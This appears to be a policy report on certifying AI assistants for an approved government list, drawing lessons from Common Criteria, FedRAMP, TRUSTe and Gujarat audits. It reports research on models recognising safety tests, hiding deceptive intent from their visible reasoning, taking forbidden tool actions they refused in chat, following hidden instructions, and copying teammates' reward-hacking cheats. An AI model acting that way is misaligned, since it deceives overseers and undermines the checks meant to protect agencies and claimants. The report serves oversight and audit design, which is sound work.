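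Developers report the same decline. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a significant drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters more because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. A listing that relied on readable reasoning as a safeguard would need to include a measurement of it for the listed version, since a newer model's reasoning might be less readable.

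### Hidden tests, interpretability and records of use

Supporters of certification can reply that all these problems affect public tests that look artificial, and that better sources of evidence exist. Each has produced results, but none yet provides all the evidence certification would need.

A hidden test stops vendors from training on its exact questions, but the model may still recognise it as a test. To make its simulations more realistic, AISI took summaries of real tasks from its own staff's use of a coding assistant, ran them through its test environment, and asked models to distinguish the results from real use. The four models, all from 2025, did little better than guessing. This is the best evidence that realistic tests are possible. But the study covered coding, for which AISI had plenty of real records, and Mythos 5.2's later result shows that the method needs to be rechecked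 for each new model. An assessor of a benefits assistant would need real caseworkers' tasks, with claimants' details removed.

Interpretability tools can reveal things that a model's written reasoning leaves out. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a blog post by akulakov, describes a case from Anthropic's documentation in which the tools detected an intention to deceive that didn't appear in the visible reasoning. For now, investigators can treat such results as leads, but nobody has shown that the tools would find every case. A laboratory can also use them only if the vendor gives it access to the model's internals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At higher levels, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's own statements. The best current practice is at the lowest level, according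 to the paper. Only the highest level would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and neither of the top two is feasible yet.

Records can show what a model did outside a planned test if someone finds the right ones. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access, it found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because the search left out a set of transcripts that Anthropic discovered only in August, while preparing files for an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other incident as serious. Most of these records came from testing and training, not from customers. OpenAI's comparison by Hsu and Arnesen did use real production decisions, and the company has started to track the gap between tests and use. According to AIAIAI.FYI's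 *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs AI agents that look for misbehaviour.

A new version has no records of use when it is submitted for certification. Certification could rely on test results at first, then require a comparison with the agency's own logs after, say, three months.

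### Claims an official list could support now

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recommend connecting each safety claim to specific evidence through an explicit argument. Where there is no agreed right answer, they allow comparative claims, such as that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. Applying this approach to the benefits assistant, with invented numbers, separates claims an assessor could defend from ones that overstate the evidence.

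| Possible claim | Supportable today? | Evidence, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Under pressure, this version contradicted its own neutral answer on 8% of 1,500 questions and refused 5% | Yes | Paired answers, with refusals counted separately |
| Its account of its work matched the log in 480 of 500 tasks | Yes | Logs that the assistant can't edit |
| It crossed a stated limit in 3% of test tasks | Yes | The exact instructions, and results with and without signs of a test |
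| The stop control ended all its processes in 300 of 300 trials | Yes | A test of the software around the model |
| It is honest | No | No test covers insincere answers that stay consistent |
| It will accept correction and limits in any situation | No | Testers can't cover every situation, and the model may recognise those they try |
| It has no harmful aims | No | Neither written reasoning nor interpretability can rule them out |

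For the last claim, even a developer with full access offers only a judgement of probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment in its models is "very unlikely", but lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain. An official list could publish an independent judgement in the same form, but it shouldn't present that judgement as a pass.

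The strongest available claim about controllability is that the stop control works, because the control can work without the model's cooperation. An administrator cuts off the assistant's account and its access to computing power, and the evaluator checks that nothing is still running, much as they would with any other software. This test wouldn't show what the assistant would do before someone stopped it, so an agency would still want the log and a way to undo the assistant's changes.

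## Fixing exactly what is listed

When an evaluator finds that an assistant's stop control worked in 300 of 300 trials, the result applies only to that control on that assistant. An agency that connects the same model to other software gets a system the evaluator never tested. Each listing therefore needs to name the exact unit the assessor examined. For AI, that unit could be a set of weights, a deployed system, a release process or a developer.

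| Unit | What an assessor could certify | What the certificate would miss | How a buyer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model tends to behave in stated tests | Effects of prompts, filters, tools and other agents | Compare file hashes, or run a statistical test on a hosted model |
| Deployed system | How one combination of weights, prompt, filters, tools and permissions behaves | Other combinations, including the same system after a change | Compare every component with the listed version |
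| Release process | That the developer runs certain tests and blocks versions that fail | Whether a version that passed has the property | Ask for the release record of the version in use |
| Developer | How the company manages safety and security across its models | How any one product behaves | Confirm who supplies the product |

The deployed system is closest to what a buyer wants to know about, because caseworkers use the whole assistant, not just the model's weights. It is also the hardest to keep fixed. A new prompt or tool creates a system that nobody has examined, so a list needs rules for such changes. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that copies of an apparently identical system can also behave differently at different sites because of local data, update schedules or other choices.

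Larger units hide differences between products. The register that McKernon and colleagues propose would group models into families and let developers maintain information only on the most capable members. An agency buying a smaller, cheaper model might find an entry for the family but no results for that model. China's registration records already have a similar problem because they list families, not versions.

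### How boundaries mislead in Common Criteria

Common Criteria precisely defines what is being certified, but buyers can still end up with a product that differs from the certified one in ways that matter, partly because vendors decide what to include in the evaluation under commercial pressure. Patel describes marketing teams that want to certify as much as possible and consultants who look for the smallest claim that will pass. If the vendor includes too much, it has to produce evidence about components it doesn't control, such as another company's software library, and the evaluation stalls. If it includes too little, the certificate doesn't cover functions that customers rely on.

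An AI vendor would face the same choice. It could list an assistant's chat window and leave out the component that reads attachments, where a benefits office would encounter hidden instructions. If it included everything, it might have to provide evidence about the training of a model it rents from another company.

Vendors can also assume that the customer will handle some security functions, as with the password checks described earlier. Patel warns that each assumption may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little for the laboratory to evaluate. For example, an AI vendor might assume that the agency's mail system removes hidden text and that its case system blocks unauthorised approvals. The listing could then be accurate even if the assistant had almost no defences of its own. An agency can protect itself by checking that each assumption holds before it switches the assistant on.

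Finally, few customers may run the certified configuration. Vendors usually describe it in a separate supplement, while administrators set up the product from the ordinary manual. Patel says administrators can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists. Some settings also disappear when the device restarts. An assessor might test an AI assistant with web search and memory off and the strictest filter on. If most agencies turn on web search because caseworkers need it, the listing describes a configuration that few agencies use.

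### One model, three entries

Suppose a vendor submits one model for listing as three products. The assessor gives each product the same 1,000 harmful requests, such as to change a claimant's bank details without the required approval. The numbers are invented.

| Entry | What the assessor keeps fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Weights and settings for generating text | Refused 700 of 1,000 requests |
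| Chat assistant | The same, plus a system prompt and filters | Refused or blocked 950 of 1,000 |
| Agent | The same, plus five tools and an account's permissions | Took a forbidden action on 240 of the 950 requests that the chat assistant had refused or blocked |

The bare model's result makes the chat assistant look worse than it is, and the chat assistant's result greatly overstates the safety of the agent, which is the only one of the three that can change the bank details.

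Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, than through direct access without a system prompt. The June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 says that Anthropic had largely dealt with some weaknesses, including in child safety, by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and was working on training future models to address them. A customer using the same weights without that prompt would not have had the fix.

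*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models using 2,304 prompts for finance, healthcare, education and law. It compared how each model handled matched requests in plain chat and with tools, checking the tool calls for forbidden actions such as skipping an approval. The models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When given tools, they made unsafe calls for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused. Qwen3-14B had nearly the highest refusal rate in chat, about 75%, but the largest gap between its chat refusals and its behavior with tools.

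Safety reminders in the system prompt also narrowed the gap, from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B and from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with a neutral prompt, but they didn't close it for any model. The prompts in the tool tests also named specific tools, so wording may explain part of the difference. None of the five models was among the strongest available, but *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a gap between safety in text and in tool calls in every frontier model tested. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), much of the change appears as soon as the model has a tool available, before anyone tells it to act. An assessor therefore can't ignore a tool just because caseworkers rarely use it.

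Agents with the same weights can also differ in how well they resist hidden instructions. VentureBeat reports that such instructions failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios against the later Opus 5 as a browser agent, but that result was for Anthropic's own software. An agency that built its own browser tool would need a new test.

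### Is safety a property of the model?

Some researchers think these differences reflect a basic mistake about where safety comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question without specifying how and where people will use the model. A phishing email, for example, can look just like an ordinary work email, because the harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model that never wrote phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. They conclude that most defences against misuse, such as existing email scanners, have to be outside the model. Similarly, the benefits assistant can't distinguish an honest change of bank details from a fraudulent one unless it can see the approval record.

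Their argument is mainly about misuse. They say it applies less strongly to accidents and hostile inputs, and accept that some material, such as child sexual abuse images, is harmful in any context. Cullen O'Keefe argues in a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful.

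Honesty and controllability depend partly on tendencies that a model acquires in training and may carry from one product to another. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call such properties "upstream" and give a model's ability to evade human control as an example. Traditional engineers assess "downstream" safety, such as how a self-driving car copes with particular roads and weather. The practical disagreement is over how well a tendency measured in one setting predicts behaviour in another.

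Anthropic relied on such a prediction in June 2026, when it announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because both use the same underlying model. This is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't cover every answer a Fable 5 customer receives. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed certain risky requests, for example in biology, to Opus 4.8, a less capable model with different weights.

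*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how well models' safety results hold up inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. It tested six leading models directly and inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question between several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, at least partly because the copies often didn't see the multiple-choice options.

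The averages hid large changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A test of the weights is still useful evidence about a system, but a buyer can't adjust the result by a standard amount for the scaffold, so somebody has to test the model and scaffold together.

### Agents that see each other's work

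Other agents are part of the context too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass, and their instructions forbade cheating to pass it. When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

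The weights were the same throughout. In another experiment, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate of an older model, GPT-4.1, from 9% to 86%. Marking cheats as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. A clean result for an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent will behave in a team.

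But the effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which supports the view that some dispositions stay with a model's weights across deployments. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most of them.

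If several copies of the benefits assistant share a case log, an assessor could add a wrongly approved claim to the log and check whether the copies start approving similar claims. Without this test, the listing should cover only assistants that have no access to each other's work.

### Checking that the listed system is the one in use

An agency that downloads weights can easily check that they are the ones the assessor tested. The list includes a hash of the tested weights, which is a short string calculated from every part of the file, and the agency compares it with the hash of its own copy. If even one number in the weights has changed, the hashes will almost certainly differ. The agency can check the system prompt, the filters and the list of tools in the same way, so it can verify most of the evaluated configuration. Many organisations compress weights to run them on cheaper machines,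 which changes the hash. The compressed model isn't necessarily worse, but somebody needs to test it.

Hosted models are harder because the buyer receives only text. A provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model under the same name. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to detect this. The auditor runs the claimed model on their own machine and calculates how surprising each reply from the service would be if that model had written it:

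z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift the scores of all replies together. The auditor removes most of this shift by adjusting one setting, the temperature, which controls how random the text is. The auditor then counts the replies that still have a z above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would produce.

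The table gives the chance of detection with 200 requests, depending on how many of them the provider sends to the substitute.

| Claimed model and type of request | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short replies | Older Qwen3.6-27B | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary use | Older Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary use | Older Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
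| Gemma-4-31B, short replies | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ordinary use | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The median chance of detecting a 10% substitution was 99% across the study's 16 combinations. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 honest services tested, and one audit cost less than $0.16 in fees. Earlier methods did much worse. The test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected a 10% substitution once the auditors had adjusted it to tolerate the same range of honest settings. TokenRhythm ran this comparison itself, using its own adapted versions of the earlier tests.

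Repeating an audit makes detection more likely but also adds false alarms. In the first row of the table, five independent audits would catch a 10% substitution about 86% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of up to 3.5% per audit, they would also wrongly flag an honest service up to 16% of the time. An agency should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of fraud.

This check has two bigger limitations for an approved list. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, which a buyer of Claude or ChatGPT doesn't have, so the developer would have to let an outside laboratory run the test. The method also deliberately tolerates changes to the provider's default system prompt, because honest providers use different ones. The test can help confirm the weights, but a changed prompt or filter could make the deployed system differ from the listed one without being detected.

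Such changes can be invisible to users. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes Anthropic's initial plan to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier models by altering some requests or steering the model without telling the user. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after strong criticism, but the product would have had the same name either way.

Patel suggests that certified devices should have a command that reports whether they are in the evaluated configuration, as some cryptographic products already do. A hosted assistant could attach a signed record to each reply that identifies the weights, prompt, filters and tools used to produce it. The agency would still have to trust the provider to report these truthfully, but it could act on a false record much more easily than on an undocumented change.

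### Certifying the process or the developer

If a service changes every week, a certified version may be out of use by the time its certificate is issued. Patel raises the possibility of certifying the process that produces new versions and examining a sample of them. Another option is to certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Neither option has a workable scheme yet, and both give up part of what a certificate now means.

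For AI, an assessor could check that a developer tests every release with new hidden-instruction attacks, records the results and blocks versions that fail. The certificate would stay valid after an update as long as the developer kept following the process, so agencies wouldn't have to choose between a certified model and a better, uncertified one.

Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that auditors should look at the whole company. An audit can be right about the product it examined but wrong about the company's risks, which they call an abstraction error. They describe four ways this can happen:

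- The auditor examines the company's best-behaved product and misses a riskier one, such as an internal model with wider permissions.
- The company uses different prompts, filters or tools from the ones the auditor examined.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in chat gets tools.
- The public service is secure but the stored weights are not, so a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

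A company audit can look for all of these, and a buyer can easily confirm which company supplies a product. But good management doesn't guarantee a good model. A developer can run every required test and still release a model that recognised the tests and behaved well during them. Models from one developer also differ, as the sabotage tests of three Claude models showed, but one certificate for Anthropic would have covered all three.

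### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how much an audit of a developer could support. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with some filters on or off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
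| AAL-2 | Months; some access to model internals, plus incident records and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
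| AAL-4 | Continuous; also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 is mostly an audit of one system, despite the focus on companies. At AAL-2 and above, auditors also check that the model they examined is the one customers use, partly with statistical signatures like those in *API-TAIL*. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

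Buyers could easily misread these levels, because a higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not a safer company. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. An approved list that showed only "AAL-3" would repeat the one-bit problem of Common Criteria.

For the benefits assistant, the listing could identify the deployed system and each of its components, and give the developer's audit on a separate line with its level, date and main findings. If the vendor then replaced the model, the agency could still use the audit to judge how far to trust the vendor's own tests of the new model, but it would need new test results on letters with hidden instructions.

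## Choosing who tests, who pays and who can refuse

Even a listing that names the exact system tested is useful only if the assessor would have reported a bad result. Under Common Criteria and FedRAMP, the vendor chooses the assessor from an approved pool and pays for the work, so an assessor that often fails products may lose customers. Governments try to prevent lenient assessments by licensing assessors and reviewing their reports, but these safeguards have often been weak. In a trial in India, pollution audits had better results when someone other than the audited company chose and paid the auditor.

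### Why weak products seek approval

Anderson and Fuloria (2009), in *Certification and Evaluation*, explain the need for certification with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. In a town with 100 used cars for sale, 50 are reliable and worth $2,000 each, and 50 are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they might offer the average value, $1,500. Owners of reliable cars won't sell at that price unless they have to, so most of the cars left on the market are lemons and the price falls towards $1,000. A trustworthy inspection would let owners of reliable cars prove that their cars are reliable.

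An agency buying an AI assistant is in much the same position as the car buyer. The vendor may know from its own tests how often the assistant followed hidden instructions, while the agency sees only a demonstration. Certification can close this gap only if a certificate costs a good vendor less than it costs a bad one. If the check is easy, the result is what economists call adverse selection, in which vendors of weak products have a strong reason to apply because buying a certificate is cheaper than fixing the product.

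Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, measured adverse selection among websites that display seals to reassure visitors. The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves. Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each registration form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

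| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Share | Share among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Edelman found that untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less. The result held when he allowed for a site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or email forms.

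BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better, but with only three untrustworthy sites among them, the difference was not statistically significant. The scheme was also slow and later closed to new applicants.

Judged by their later behaviour, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that trustworthy early members gave the seal a good reputation, and less trustworthy sites could then buy the seal to benefit from it. The same could happen to a list of trusted AI systems that started with the most careful developers and relaxed its checks as more companies applied.

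TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending members hundreds of emails a week, so a site could follow those rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors seem to have read the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, and buyers misread narrow government listings the same way.

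### When the vendor chooses the laboratory

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces computer security certification to a 1970 report for the US Defense Department, which recommended that evaluators work for the head of the department responsible for the computer system. The NSA later evaluated products itself, but a vendor needed a government sponsor to have a product evaluated and often waited two or three years. European governments instead let vendors choose and hire commercial laboratories for all but the highest levels of certification, and Common Criteria adopted that model. The change made more evaluations possible but gave laboratories a reason to please vendors.

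Vendors tend to prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Governments can revoke a laboratory's licence, but as of 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no government that had done so. Laboratories complained that they had lost business because of their high standards.

Revoking a licence, or even challenging a result, can embarrass the government that issued the licence. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel, were insecure. France wrote a Protection Profile that suited its own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. According to Anderson and Fuloria, Britain accepted the result rather than undermine confidence in its own licensing system.

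#### The PIN device

The Ingenico i3300, the PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a paperclip, is a more extreme case. Murdoch and colleagues found that it had never received a Common Criteria certificate, although Patel calls it certified. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it under a scheme run by APACS, the British banks' trade association, but no government body had reviewed the work.

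The scheme required that tampering with a single device cost at least $25,000, but a paperclip picked up unencrypted PINs and card details, and the device had a rear compartment where a criminal could hide the recording equipment. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs. APACS kept the evaluation report and the laboratory's name confidential, so nobody outside the scheme could hold the laboratory responsible. APACS called such devices "Common Criteria evaluated", while some vendors advertised them as certified. GCHQ, the British agency responsible for Common Criteria, disclaimed all responsibility.

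Bank customers bore some of the cost. When they disputed a payment, banks cited certification as evidence that the customer had been careless or was lying, and often withheld the test report. A list of approved AI systems could put benefit claimants in the same position. A claimant who says an AI assistant misread a letter may be told that the government has approved the assistant, and will need the test report to challenge that response.

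### What three tries do to a list

A vendor can get an unsafe product listed even when the laboratory is honest. Suppose one in ten products is unsafe, and a test catches 60% of the unsafe products and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 products, 40 of the 100 unsafe ones and 855 of the 900 safe ones pass, so 4.5% of the listed products (40 of 895) are unsafe.

If vendors can try three independent laboratories and submit any pass, an unsafe product has a 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, chance of failing all three, so 78% of unsafe products get through. Nearly all the safe ones pass too, and the unsafe share of the list rises to 8%. The table also covers two other arrangements.

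| Rule | Unsafe products that pass | Safe products that pass | Unsafe share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, one try | 40% | 95% | 4.5% |
| A pass from any of three laboratories | 78% | Almost 100% | 8.0% |
| One try, at a lax laboratory that catches only 20% of unsafe products | 80% | 95% | 8.6% |
| Passes from all three laboratories | 6% | 86% | 0.8% |

One lax laboratory can do as much damage as giving vendors three tries at good ones, because every vendor with something to hide can go there. Requiring products to pass three tests makes the list much safer, but it triples the cost of testing and excludes 14% of safe products. If adverse selection meant that all the unsafe products but only half the safe ones applied, even the single test would leave 8.6% of the list unsafe.

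Testing a product at several laboratories helps a vendor only if results vary between them, and attacks on AI systems vary with the tester. In the invented listing for the benefits assistant, only one of three testers got a false claim approved, so a vendor that could choose among their reports could have submitted one that showed no false approval. A list can prevent this by requiring vendors to register each test before it starts and laboratories to send every result to the government, including failures.

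### Microsoft's GCC High

A government reviewer can refuse a product that an assessor has passed, but refusing gets harder once agencies depend on the product. The best-documented example is Microsoft's GCC High, a suite of cloud services for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed the case from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

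Microsoft's assessor and the Justice Department had reviewed GCC High before it reached FedRAMP in April 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where the service encrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted. Members of the FedRAMP team said that Amazon and Google routinely provided those details.

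The assessors Microsoft hired, first Coalfire and then Kratos, also had doubts. A former reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to give their clients or put in official reports. This helped FedRAMP learn about problems, but an agency that read only the official report would have missed them. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos could have lost its accreditation as a result.

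In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions, but still didn't have the diagrams. Conrad told Microsoft that it would have to start again if it wanted an authorization.

Microsoft and the Justice Department fought the decision. A Justice official said that John Bergin, Microsoft's representative, urged the department to "throw around our weight". At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the department and the assessor. Melinda Rogers, the department's chief information officer, supported him and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who were there. Rogers had approved GCC High for the department and would have been the official responsible if hackers had broken into it while it lacked FedRAMP's approval. The department also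 couldn't easily stop using the service, which was spreading to other agencies and military contractors.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems, including with how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" but recommended approval with conditions, because a refusal would affect agencies already using GCC High. FedRAMP authorised the service on 26 December 2024 and warned agencies of unknown risks in an attached report.

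#### The replies

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible. Bergin acknowledged something was always missing from the diagrams, but blamed the lack of a standard for drawing them. Microsoft says it never received the 2024 team's criticism and knew of no private complaints from its assessors. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams, and that its talks with FedRAMP were a normal part of the review. Coalfire declined to answer questions.

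The GSA, which houses FedRAMP, said paying assessors creates no inherent conflict of interest for professionals who meet ethical and contractual standards. It also said assessors should report such problems formally. It told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. GCC High seems to have fallen short of even that standard, since the 2024 team found that gaps in Microsoft's documentation made it harder for agencies to make informed decisions.

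FedRAMP's own summary shows that it approved GCC High even though its reviewers couldn't properly assess the service. This is a form of vendor capture, in which listed companies gain enough influence over assessors or officials to weaken the check. Capture can happen without bribery, because an agency that relies on a product has its own reasons to want it approved. ProPublica's investigation doesn't show that GCC High was less secure than its competitors, and some of the investigation's most important sources are anonymous.

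Officials may also hope to work for the companies they deal with. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the job and the decisions on GCC High. For AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues recommend a compulsory waiting period before people move between industry and audit roles.

AI assistants could create the same pressure. FedRAMP's AI priority list favours services that agencies are already asking for, so a service may have powerful supporters before anyone has finished assessing it. The people running a list could limit this pressure by allowing only small trials before a decision, each with an end date and a plan for returning to the old system.

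### Changing who pays in Gujarat

The best evidence that incentives affect what assessors report comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off inaccurate auditors. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($510) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 ($850), so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

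Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, ran a randomised trial with 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. In the control group, plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
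- Independent technical staff repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits, typically about six days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

According to University of Chicago Urban Labs, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, a fall of 23 percentage points.

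Duflo and colleagues also looked at particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the control group, 73% of auditors' readings fell in that range, but only 19% of the repeat measurements did. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%, so auditors were much more accurate but probably still reported some false readings.

Plants under the new system then polluted less than the others. About six months after the last audits, their average biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, was about 150 milligrams per litre, compared with 300 in the other plants. Their particulates were below 200 parts per million, compared with more than 250, although the legal limit was 150.

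The researchers also tested whether more government inspections would help by raising the average from 1.4 to 3.1 a year in a randomly chosen set of plants. The regulator issued more citations and warnings to these plants, but did not significantly increase costly penalties, and preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. An approved list could have the same problem if its operator ordered more tests but rarely refused an applicant.

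Proper audits and repeat checks cost about $580 more per plant each year. Gujarat's regulator reformed its audit system in 2015 and now requires random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The trial introduced random assignment together with central payments and repeat checks, so its results don't show how much random assignment would achieve without them.

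#### How far the comparison goes

The trial is strong evidence that assessors report more truthfully when the company they assess can't hire or fire them. But auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure particulates, so an honest one with the right equipment would get a roughly correct result. An honest AI assessor can still pass a deceptive model that detects it is being tested, and better incentives for assessors wouldn't fix that weakness in the tests.

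Repeat checks would also be harder for a hosted assistant. A second laboratory could repeat a test on fixed weights, but a provider might have changed the assistant within six days, so the two laboratories could disagree even if both were right.

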